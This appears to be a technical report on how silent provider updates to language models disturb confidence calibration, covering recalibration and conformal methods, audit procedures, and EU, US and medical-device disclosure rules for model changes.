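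- **The order changes.** A change in w makes some proposals overtake others. Two proposals with the same old score can now have different new ones, so no map from old scores to new ones can be right for both. The deployer has to score the old proposals again with the new version.
- **The scores lose resolution.** If g becomes nearly flat, good and bad proposals get the same score. A map gives equal scores equal corrections, so it can't separate them again, and the deployer should not use the new version for this task.

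Zhang and Yang tested three updates, each replacing an open model with the next in its family. The table shows the results for proposals chosen without regard to their flaws. Rank agreement is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two versions put every pair of proposals in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| Replacement | Change in mean score (standard deviations) | Rank agreement | Share of the top 30% replaced | Main problem |
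|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | Origin |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 harsher, within chance | 0.51 | 39% | Order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | Resolution |

Part of the turnover at the top is noise, because the same version gives different scores on a second run. The change of version added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 14 for Mistral and 35 for Gemma, although Gemma's mean score barely moved.

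The new Gemma scored weak proposals lower than the old version did and strong ones higher. This reversal rules out correcting every score by the same amount, but not rescaling the scores, so it doesn't by itself support Zhang and Yang's view that no single correction can work. Their better evidence is that, for both Gemma and Qwen, a straight-line map fitted to all the proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores changed. Recalibration could correct most of Qwen's average shift, but it could not predict the new scores of particular proposals.

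Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but it still wrote specific comments on each one, and its lists of defects distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread, and the scores did not collapse on code reviews. A deployer with this problem should therefore try another prompt or another source of scores before giving up on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave every answer a confidence of at least 90 in Sánchez's test on financial documents, may need similar treatment.

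To find out which problem a new version has, Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls. Scoring 48 proposals twice with both versions, for example, takes 192. The proposals should include some known to be sound and some known to be flawed. The deployer then asks three questions in order:

1. Do more than half of the new scores share one value, or does the new version separate sound from flawed proposals by less than 0.30 standard deviations? If so, don't deploy it.
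2. Do the two versions' rankings agree less with each other than each version's ranking agrees with its own second run? If so, score everything again or keep the old version.
3. Do more than 10% of decisions at the cut-off change? If so, recalibrate.

The rule about rankings may be too strict. On the larger pool of proposals, all three replacements agreed with the original model less than either model agreed with itself, so the rule would have required complete rescoring instead of recalibration even for Qwen. The researchers also chose the thresholds after seeing much of the data.

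Zhang and Yang then tried the audit on two pairs of commercial models without changing the thresholds, and it recommended recalibration for both. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations harsher than GPT-5.4 on the 48 audit proposals, and 12.5% of decisions changed. On the larger pool, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and 33% of decisions changed, so the audit had identified the right kind of problem but badly underestimated its size. Recalibration cut the disagreement to 19% of decisions. For DeepSeek's flash and pro models, they ran only the small audit.

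After a silent update, a deployer usually can't run the old version again, so it can use this audit only if it saved two sets of that version's scores beforehand. Without them, it can still check whether the new scores have collapsed, and it can fit a map to new labels, but it can't tell how much the order has changed. In that case, it should avoid mixing scores from before and after the update in one ranked list, such as a review queue that puts the least confident answers first.

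## Should correction run continuously or wait for an alarm?

A deployer with a recalibration map or a conformal threshold has to decide when to change it. The deployer can have software adjust the correction slightly after every labelled case, or keep it fixed until a monitor raises an alarm and then fit a new one.

Continuous correction works best for changes too small to set off an alarm. If accuracy on the company's high-confidence answers fell from 95% to 94%, a test would need about 3,900 labels to detect the drop, and a fixed map would be slightly wrong until then. A continuous correction would start adjusting with the first few labels.

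Waiting works best when changes are rare, because each adjustment to an unchanged model adds random error. Log loss gives a rough measure of this error. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the confidence score gave to the actual outcome. After the company's update, the raw scores have a log loss about 0.031 higher than they would after correction with the best two-number map. Refitting that map on the latest n random labels adds about 1/n on average through estimation error, whether or not the model has changed. With a window of 100 labels, refitting adds as much log loss over a year as leaving one such update uncorrected for four months. With 1,000 labels, it adds only as much as leaving the update uncorrected for 12 days, but at 40 labels a day the window takes 25 days to fill with answers from the new model.

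### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed a simple continuous method for conformal sets. An ordinary conformal threshold aims at a fixed error rate α, such as 0.1. The adaptive method builds each set with a working level α(t) instead, and changes the level after each label:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here err(t) is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A lower level produces larger sets. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001, so the level holds steady only if there are nine hits for every miss.

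Gibbs and Candès prove that, however the data change, the share of misses over the first T cases differs from α by at most

(max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (γT)

If the level falls below 0, the method includes every possible answer and cannot miss, and if the level rises above 1, the method includes none and always misses. The level therefore stays within γ of the range from 0 to 1. This bounds the sum of all the updates, which in turn limits the total number of excess misses.

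With a starting level of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the bound is 91/T, so coverage must lie between roughly 81% and 99% after 1,000 cases, and between roughly 89% and 91% after 10,000.

This long-run average can stay almost the same even if the method misses often in the days after a sudden update. After 10,000 cases with exactly 10% misses, the method could miss 12 times in a row before the level fell below 0, and the overall share of misses would rise only to about 10.1%.

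A typical update would do less damage. Suppose a hospital uses conformal sets of billing codes, and after an update the level has to fall from 0.10 to 0.04 to restore 90% coverage. While the level falls, the method makes about (0.10 − 0.04)/γ excess misses, or 6 with γ = 0.01. If the hospital labels one random letter in 20, those 6 correspond to about 120 excess misses among all its letters. A larger γ would shorten the adjustment but make the level less stable when the model hasn't changed. Without an update, the level varies around 0.10 with a standard deviation of about 0.02 if γ = 0.01, and about 0.07 if γ = 0.1.

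Gibbs and Candès tested the method on votes from about 3,000 counties in the 2020 US presidential election, fed in one time zone at a time. Fixed thresholds lost coverage when the time zone changed, while adaptive ones stayed close to 90%. But coverage was averaged over 300 counties, which would smooth out a short dip. In simulations from *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025), four standard versions of the adaptive method covered 91% to 96% of outcomes overall, above the 90% target, yet struggled to adapt after a sudden shift. A deployer can check its own settings by simulating an abrupt change and measuring how long coverage stays low. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) measures this by counting the cases from when coverage over the last 100 falls below 89% until it recovers.

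The method also assumes that each label arrives before the next case, and Gibbs and Candès left late labels as an open problem. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves that a related guarantee holds when labels arrive up to D cases late, but the terms that depend on the step size grow by a factor of D. If the bound above grew the same way, a two-week delay at 40 labels a day would raise it from 0.009 to about 0.065 after 10,000 cases. Another solution, from *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), is to run a separate copy of the algorithm for each round of delay. With 1,000 questions a day and a two-week delay, the company would need 14,000 copies, each handling one question every two weeks.

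### Updating a recalibration map after every label

*Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2023) applies the same idea to the two-number recalibration map. After each label, the method moves the map's intercept and slope in the direction that would have reduced the latest error. The steps tend to shrink as labels accumulate, which keeps the map stable but slows its response to a model update that follows a long period without one.

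They prove a limit on regret, which is how much more total log loss the method has than the best fixed map chosen in hindsight. For one version, if confidence stays between 0.01 and 0.99, regret after T labels is at most

22B · ln(BT)

where B, at least 1, limits the size of the intercept and slope. With B = 1, the average regret falls below 0.031, the harm from the company's update, only after about 6,300 labels. This is a worst case, and the method would normally learn much faster. A more basic problem is that the comparison is with a single fixed map. If the provider updates the model halfway through, the best single map is a compromise that fits neither version.

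Low regret doesn't ensure good calibration either, because even the best two-number map may fit badly. Gupta and Ramdas therefore add a step that groups the corrected scores into bins and chooses randomly between nearby values in each bin. With bins of width ε and T labels, the expected calibration error is then at most ε/2 + 2/(ε√T), even if an adversary picks the outcomes. For ten bins and 10,000 labels, this bound is 0.25, which is far too loose for a company with a bar at 0.90.

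The method did better in practice than these bounds suggest. It had lower calibration error than a fixed map on four public data sets, which the researchers sorted to create gradual drift, for example by ordering a bank's customers roughly by age. A map refitted at regular intervals did almost as well. None of these tests included a sudden replacement of the underlying model.

*Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that keeps a probability distribution over the intercept and slope instead of a single estimate. The distribution starts centred on the original map, and each label shifts it according to Bayes' rule. The corrected confidence averages over the maps that remain plausible, so a few odd labels have little effect.

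Feng and colleagues prove one limit on how much the method's average log loss can exceed that of the original model left alone, and another on how much it can exceed that of the best sequence of corrections chosen in hindsight. When the method estimates d parameters, the first limit shrinks roughly as (d/T) · ln(1 + T/d).

Their simpler version assumes that one map is correct throughout, so it gives old labels as much weight as new ones. If a group of answers has 1,000 old labels that were 95% right and 100 new ones that are 88% right, the pooled estimate is still 94.4%. A second version allows for a chosen probability that the correct map has just changed. The researchers tested both on predictions of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease across 108,002 hospital admissions. An index of calibration error, ideally 0, fell from 1.53 to 0.69 with the simpler version and to 0.45 with the second,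 while the AUROC hardly changed.

In one of their simulations, which resembles a bad silent update, they suddenly refitted the underlying model partway through on only the latest 30 cases. Every online method got worse at first and then recovered. But the software could still fall back on the original model's scores, which a deployer usually loses in a silent update. For such a deployer, the guarantee means that correction will do little worse on average than applying the old map to the new model's scores, which may already be much worse than the old model's.

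### Trials in medicine

The COVID-19 study *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* comes closest to a direct comparison of the two policies. Most of its methods waited for an alarm, but one Bayesian method updated the model at every 500-patient step of the 2,000-patient window. These are the results for a logistic regression model on 25,677 later patients in and around New York:

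| Policy | Average gap between predicted and observed risk |
|---|---|
| Never update | 0.116 |
| Bayesian update at every step | 0.024 |
| Correct the intercept on an alarm | 0.017 |
| Correct intercept and slope on an alarm | 0.015 |

Waiting for an alarm did slightly better, but the Bayesian method also re-estimated every weight in the model, so the difference may not be due to timing. Both policies were far better than doing nothing. The researchers had to wait 28 days to learn whether each patient had survived. When they assumed outcomes were available immediately, the results looked better than a hospital could achieve.

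Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, simulated 600 data sets and updated a survival model every quarter. When the event rate stayed at 5% a year, so that there was nothing to correct, updating moved the calibration intercept and slope further from their ideal values than leaving the model alone did. When the rate gradually fell to 2% or rose to 8%, every updating method improved calibration, and quarterly updates generally improved it more than a single update.

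Their results on real data were mixed. They used the records of a million British patients to update a model of the risk of catching and dying from COVID-19. With an intercept correction fitted to August–October 2020, the model had a calibration intercept of 3.16 over the next three months, compared with 0.56 for the original model. The correction was fitted to a quiet period just before the winter wave, so it predicted far too few deaths. Refitting and Bayesian updating did much better in those three months, probably because they could use local case rates as a predictor, but the original model had the best intercept in the final period. A provider that updates a model and then reverses the change could cause the same problem, because each correction would be fitted to the previous version.

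### When people act on the predictions

Automatic correction is riskier when people act on the predictions, because their actions change the labels. In a 2023 intensive-care simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues, a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining because of this effect. The model flagged patients who were likely to die, and doctors saved some of them by responding. Those patients' records then showed severe illness on arrival followed by survival, so a model retrained on them underestimated how dangerous severe illness is without treatment.

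Using one model can also distort the data used to build another. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation in which a mortality model built after the hospital started using a kidney injury model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, probably because preventing kidney injuries also prevents some deaths. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions about how doctors respond. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* reports that the researchers want hospitals to track which patients the predictions affected.

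Only the answers the company reviews get labels. Suppose its software continuously corrects the intercept using only the review queue. After the update, answers in the queue have a confidence of 0.70 and are right 73% of the time, so the software raises every score. A raw 0.95 becomes about 0.957, although those answers are right only 88% of the time. The raw score needed to skip review drops from 0.90 to about 0.886, so more answers could go out unread and unlabelled. Random checks of high-confidence answers, properly weighted, would break this feedback loop.

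The problem is harder in hospitals. Feng and colleagues suggest withholding predictions for a random group of patients to learn what happens when predictions aren't used, but they acknowledge that this poses substantial challenges.

### Restarting after an alarm

Silent updates are usually rare and abrupt, so a sensible default is to keep the map fixed, watch for changes, and start again when one occurs. A deployer can make small continuous corrections between restarts if it gets enough randomly sampled labels. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) studies a policy of this kind, which monitors coverage and resets the threshold when coverage becomes unreliable. According to the paper, measuring coverage from only one starting point can miss a change, so the monitor should check several stretches of recent data.

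A false alarm need not do much harm. In *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (2026), adaptive conformal inference discarded its old scores at an announced date and started using the new ones once it had ten. When no change came, coverage after the restart averaged 90.01% over 200 simulations, the same as without a restart. In any single simulation, though, a threshold based on only ten scores can be well off. A deployer with an audit set can avoid relying on so few scores by running a few hundred labelled questions immediately.

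Providers control the weights, so they could respond to an alarm by retraining the model. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) describes software that watches for a shift in the uncertainty of a model's output. After an alarm, the software trains the model's stated confidence towards the model's own judgement of whether its answer is true, without human labels. Calibration error fell by 56% to 78% in four small models, with training on only 6% to 26% of the questions. The alarms responded to new kinds of question rather than to a replaced model.

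### What the deployer needs

Continuous correction needs a steady supply of representative labels that arrive quickly. If labels arrive two weeks late, the correction software spends the first two weeks after an update learning from the old model's answers. A deployer that waits for an alarm needs fewer live labels, because its audit set is already labeled, but it also needs a monitor that detects the change.

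Under either policy, the deployer should store each answer's raw confidence, corrected confidence, date, model name and the correction map in use. If it keeps only corrected scores from a map that changed every day, it may not be able to tell later whether the model or the map went wrong. Hospitals should also record whether anyone acted on the prediction.

The deployer also needs to be able to undo a correction. Software that corrects continuously should save regular copies of its map and stop for human approval if the map changes by an unusual amount. The deployer can roll back the model itself only while the provider still offers the old version. If the provider restores that version without notice, a deployer that saved samples of the version's output can recognise it with a label-free test and restore the matching map the same day.

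## What must providers disclose about updates today?

The main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York don't require providers to announce every update or report how it changed calibration. If providers did both, deployers would need fewer alarms and audits. The laws do require providers to document their models, but the strictest reporting duties concern catastrophic risks, and some of the most useful information goes only to regulators.

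### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb for which models count. The model must be able to generate language, images or video, and its training must have taken more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. For many language models, training compute is roughly

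6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the Act covers even fairly small models.

The current legal text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires providers to keep two sets of documentation up to date. One describes the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and regulators can request it. The other is for downstream providers, the companies that integrate the model into their own AI systems. These include a deployer that builds a product on the model, but not a hospital that buys the finished product, which would have to ask its vendor for the information.

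The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum information that documentation for downstream providers must contain. This includes the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, input and output formats, licence and training data, as well as the versions of related software. The list doesn't mention confidence, calibration or a history of changes. Providers must report evaluation results only in their documentation for regulators.

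Article 53 also requires the documentation to give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A deployer could cite this to ask for more information, since overconfidence is arguably a limitation. But a provider could disagree, or withhold the information as a trade secret.

The article doesn't set a deadline for revising the documentation after an update or require providers to alert anyone. A provider could comply by editing a document that its customers rarely open.

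In its guidelines, the European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and says the documentation must stay current throughout. Providers therefore can't avoid the duty by arguing that an update is too small to create a new model. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, also concludes that the original provider's later work never creates a new model. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

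This reading also has a drawback for deployers. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. This extra time covers a model's whole lifecycle, so a provider could retrain a 2024 model this winter and still have until that date to document it properly.

Companies that host open models may have no duty to disclose updates. According to Orrick, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits takes far less compute. The Act also exempts developers of free and open-source models from both sets of documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. Yet most of the changes Chauvin and colleagues detected were to open-weight models.

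### The EU's Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to revising their documentation after relevant changes, including for "updated versions of the same model". Signatories must keep earlier versions for ten years, but they promise downstream providers only the latest one. Deployers should therefore save a copy whenever the documentation changes.

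Signatories also agree to answer downstream providers' requests for additional information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. The information must be necessary for understanding the model's capabilities and limitations or for complying with the Act, and trade secrets remain protected. After a label-free alarm, a deployer could ask whether the model changed that day and whether the provider has tested its calibration, though the answer might come too late to prevent much harm.

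The code's *Model Documentation Form* gives downstream providers the names of the model's public versions, but has no field for calibration. Only regulators receive evidence of the model's authenticity. For a downloadable model, this could be a secure hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. For a model that runs on the provider's servers, the form suggests the service's web address. That address can stay the same after a silent update, so it wouldn't reveal the update even to a regulator.

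The code has stricter rules for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a provider of such a model sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The report explains why the model's risks are acceptable and includes the model's system prompt.

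The provider must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. One example is further post-training that materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. If the provider makes the change deliberately, it must finish the updated report before releasing the change. The AI Office normally gets access within five business days of a confirmed update. For its most capable models, a provider must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

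Each updated report contains a changelog with the date of the revision and the reasons for it. Deployers would find this very useful, but providers have to publish only a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Systemic risk is also a poor trigger for disclosing calibration changes, because an update that made a model overconfident about billing codes would rarely affect assessments of whether it could help build a weapon.

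Serious harm can trigger a separate report. A provider must tell the AI Office within 10 days of learning that its model directly or indirectly led to a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. This rule could cover a badly calibrated hospital tool, but only after the tool had harmed a patient.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission, downstream providers can also file a complaint, but they must give reasons and allege an infringement of the Act. Updating a model is legal, so a deployer would have to prove more than a silent update, for example that the documentation no longer matched the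 model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting compute from any later fine-tuning by the developer. The 8-billion-parameter model above was trained with about 1/140 of that amount.

*SB 53*, as reproduced by GovBuddy (2025), requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial. If they make a material change to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. Smaller frontier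 developers must also publish transparency reports, but they don't need a framework, so they can decide which modifications are substantial without explaining how.

An ordinary update therefore probably doesn't count, although a large round of retraining might. A developer's criteria are likely to focus on catastrophic risk, since the framework is meant to address it. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack the model carries out on its own.

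OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to meet both SB 53 and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Worse calibration on discharge letters doesn't fall into any of these categories.

Even when an update triggers a transparency report, the report doesn't have to include the calibration information deployers need. It must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and contact details for the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments. The law encourages developers to disclose more and lets them put the required information in a system card. Anthropic has proposed a similar trigger for national rules, under which developers would update their system cards after substantially modifying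 a model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The original version did not require a transparency report, but this year's amendment added one modelled on California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The bill text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same trigger and required contents as California's, so it leaves the same gap.

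New York also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 72 hours. These incidents involve deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, so miscalibration alone wouldn't qualify.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, but it covers the company rather than its models. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the contents, which are mainly names, addresses, owners and contacts. A developer must renew the statement every two years or when this information materially changes, so a model update wouldn't require a new filing. The state office can write rules to implement the law and could use them to clarify what "substantially modified" means.

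New York's RAISE Act does not cover hosts that only serve other companies' models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only use, host, license or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers. The Act would therefore not require such a host to report redirecting an old model name to a different model, as Together AI did in January 2026.

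### Planned changes to medical devices

Under US medical device law, a maker can agree on future changes with the regulator in advance. In December 2022, Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve predetermined change control plans. The maker doesn't need a new application for a later change that the plan covers, but generally does need one for a significant change outside the plan.

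The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts:

1. A description of the changes the maker intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results a new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

For example, the maker of a sepsis model could plan to retrain it every quarter. The protocol might require a test on 5,000 recent admissions and allow a release only if the calibration slope was between 0.9 and 1.1. If a new version had a slope of 0.7, the maker would have to keep the old one. Under the guidance, a plan covers calibration only if the maker includes it or the FDA asks for it. The guidance also recommends that makers tell users about changes through the device's labelling.

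These plans work because the maker controls the model. A maker whose device relies on a general-purpose language model could plan its own switches between pinned versions, but it couldn't specify or test a silent update in advance. The plans also apply only to software that legally counts as a medical device. Software that only handles billing generally doesn't, so the plans wouldn't protect a hospital that uses a language model to assign billing codes.

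Since January 2025, a separate US rule has required developers of certified electronic health records software to give users certain information about the predictive tools they supply, including how well a tool performed in tests, how the developer monitors its validity over time and how often the developer updates it. These disclosures are closer to what deployers need than anything in the AI laws, although the rule doesn't name calibration or require a notice for each update. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these requirements, so hospitals should check that they still apply.

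### What providers promise voluntarily

Pinned versions give deployers some protection that the law doesn't. OpenAI gives a general assurance of consistency, while Anthropic promises only that the weights will stay fixed. Anthropic's narrower promise is more useful for planning because Anthropic also tells deployers which other parts can change. Neither company mentions calibration in its promise.

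Providers also announce some changes in changelogs and on help pages, but customers have to look for them. A deployer could have software check these pages every day and run the audit set whenever a relevant entry appears. This would cost almost nothing, but it would miss changes the provider considers too small to list or doesn't know about, such as bugs.

The model identifiers returned with responses can reveal some switches, such as Fable 5's automatic fallback, but not changes to a filter or the serving software. Deployers of the strongest models often can't get log probabilities, so they must use tests that need only text.

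System cards would be a natural place to report calibration, and providers know how to measure it. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report included reliability diagrams for part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The expected calibration error was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. Deployers would need the same comparison between the old and new versions of a model, ideally on questions like their own.

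| Rule or practice | What triggers disclosure | Who gets the information | How soon | Is calibration covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | A change that makes the documentation out of date | Downstream providers, and regulators on request | No deadline | Not by name |
| EU code, transparency chapter | Relevant changes, including updated versions | Downstream providers, and regulators on request | No deadline for revisions, 14 days for answers to downstream requests | No, but a deployer can ask |
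| EU code, safety chapter | A change that materially undermines the case that risks are acceptable | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | Report finished before a deliberate change is released, then sent within five business days | No |
| California's SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | The public | Before or at release | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same as in California | The public | Before or at release | No |
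| FDA change control plans | Planned changes to a medical device | The FDA, and users through labelling | The FDA reviews the plan before the changes | Only if the plan includes it |
| US health-records rule, which the government proposed cutting in December 2025 | Supplying a predictive tool, with information kept current | Users of the records software | No notice for each update | Test performance, but not calibration by name |
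| Pinned versions | The provider releases a new version under a new name | Customers who choose a version | Before they switch | No |
| Changelogs and help pages | Changes the provider decides to list | Anyone who checks | Varies | No general commitment |

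## What should providers be obliged to disclose?

A provider knows when it deliberately changes a model, but a deployer has to infer the date from tests. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined this gap by checking the public documents and APIs of nine model developers and seven hosting services. All nine developers used versioned model names, but only five documented a version that customers could pin, and only two published which version each alias currently pointed to. None offered a way to check that the model answering a request was the one in its published safety tests.

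### Change logs and advance notice

The least burdensome duty would be to keep a public log listing the date of every change and the models affected. A deployer could rerun its audit set the same day, start a new calibration test from that date, and keep older labels separate. The company with a threshold of 0.90 needs about three days of random checks to notice its update, so a same-day log entry could keep about 200 extra wrong answers from reaching customers. The log would also include changes that a one-letter test prompt misses, such as a stricter biology filter.

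The main burden on the provider is consistently recording changes to weights, prompts, filters and software in one place. Eight of the nine developers already keep a changelog, but Abraham and Bucknall found that most entries are about launches and prices. At most four developers described changes in the behaviour of individual versions. Only two offered a machine-readable feed, which would let a deployer's software start an audit without anyone reading the entry.

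Advance notice would also let the deployer save the old model's answers and confidence scores before the update. Zhang and Yang's audit, for example, requires two sets of scores from the old version. A week's notice would be enough for this, even if the deployer couldn't try the new version yet. But the provider would have to delay every improvement by a week, which is a greater burden than writing a log entry.

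### Keeping old versions available

A minimum lifetime for pinned versions would spread the cost of calibration over more days. If each new version words its answers differently, the company has to regrade all 1,000 audit questions at $2 each, or $2,000 per version. That is about $67 a day if versions last a month and about $5.50 a day if they last a year. However, the provider would have to reserve chips for a model that fewer and fewer customers use.

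The promise also has to cover more than the version's name. The hosting service Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its files and keeps old deployments available. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that truly fixed versions are practical. Such versions are probably easier to offer for open models than for a closed service whose filters change constantly.

An overlap period, when the old and new versions both run, would help most with repairing confidence estimates. The deployer could put the same questions to both versions, fit a new recalibration map before switching, and return to the old version if the new one did badly.

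The overlap should be longer when labels take longer to arrive. The company needs about five days of random checks to detect a fall from 95% right to 90%, so with a two-week wait for labels it would need about three weeks of overlap. A hospital that waits eight weeks for a diagnosis would need more than two months. These estimates are inferred from the earlier examples, not taken from a published proposal, but they suggest that a fixed overlap of a few days would help only deployers with good audit sets.

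An overlap requires the provider to run two models at once, though some overlaps already happen by accident. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud listed it until September, 143 days later. A deployer could use such a period to compare versions, but would have to allow for differences between the two services' filters and software.

### Calibration results and log probabilities

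Providers could also run a fixed set of questions on each version and publish the calibration intercept and slope, the AUROC and the average overconfidence. The results should cover each kind of confidence the service offers, because an update can affect stated percentages and token probabilities differently. Deployers would learn the likely direction of a change before grading any answers, and could decide how urgently to run their own audits.

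Users could not rely on the provider's published figures to recalibrate the model's confidence estimates, because the provider's questions and labels may differ from their own. For example, Epic's definition of sepsis differed from the University of Michigan's.

This duty would require fairly little extra work. Six of the nine developers already publish safety comparisons between versions and could add calibration to them. With 5,000 questions and the same variability as in the company's audit, the standard error of a change in overconfidence would be about 0.004, small enough to detect a change of 0.02. The bigger problem is that providers may train their models to do well on the test. For their own proposed tests, Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, though they expect this to reduce the problem, not eliminate it.

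Log probabilities reveal some model changes that text-only tests miss, and they give deployers another source of confidence scores. These are better reasons to require providers to disclose them than cheaper detection, because deployers can already monitor a model through text alone for a few dollars a year.

Providers have a serious reason to withhold log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues cite research that used them to recover a model's hidden dimension (the width of its internal layers) and one of its layers, and other research that recovered prompts. According to Cai and colleagues, several providers removed or restricted a related setting, which let users adjust the scores of chosen tokens, after researchers showed it could help reconstruct a model's full output scores.

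Chauvin therefore asks for log probabilities mainly from open-weight models and models behind the frontier, where copying isn't a threat. This is sensible because a company that hosts a downloadable model has no weights to protect. Chauvin doesn't propose it, but a provider of a closed model could return log probabilities for only a few fixed test prompts. Users could then still run the cheap test for changes, and copiers would learn very little, but users would not get confidence scores for real questions.

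### Proving which model answered

Even with all these duties, the deployer has to trust the provider. Trusted hardware, activation fingerprints and zero-knowledge proofs would reduce that dependence. They can show that the model is the one for which the deployer fitted its calibration map, but they don't measure calibration.

**Trusted hardware** is a sealed area of a chip that the server's operator can't tamper with. The chip can sign a statement of which software and weights it has loaded, and a deployer can compare that statement with an earlier one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a throughput loss on Nvidia's B200 chips of 1–3% with a well-configured system and 30–40% with standard settings. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found a loss of 4–8% on the older H100. Users may notice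 slower replies more than lost throughput, since *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that replies took 21–30% longer.

The deployer has to trust the chip's maker instead of the provider. Song (2026) also objects in *FlashProve-Next* that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. This matters in practice because Anthropic has served Claude on TPUs, where one of its 2025 faults occurred.

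**Activation fingerprints** are short records of a model's internal activity. An ordinary hash changes completely if one number changes, so harmless rounding differences would cause false alarms. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids this by giving similar inputs similar codes. *TOPLOC* (2025) applies it to the largest activations in the model's last hidden layer, and needs less than a thousandth of the storage required to save the activations directly. A checker runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the results.

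*TOPLOC* reports perfect detection of changes to the model, prompt or precision. But *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect quantization, which reduces precision. DiFR's own fingerprint detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from two tokens of output. Fingerprints typically add only 5 to 20 bytes per token, but whoever checks them needs the model's weights. Customers of closed models don't have the weights, so an auditor with confidential access would have to do the checking.

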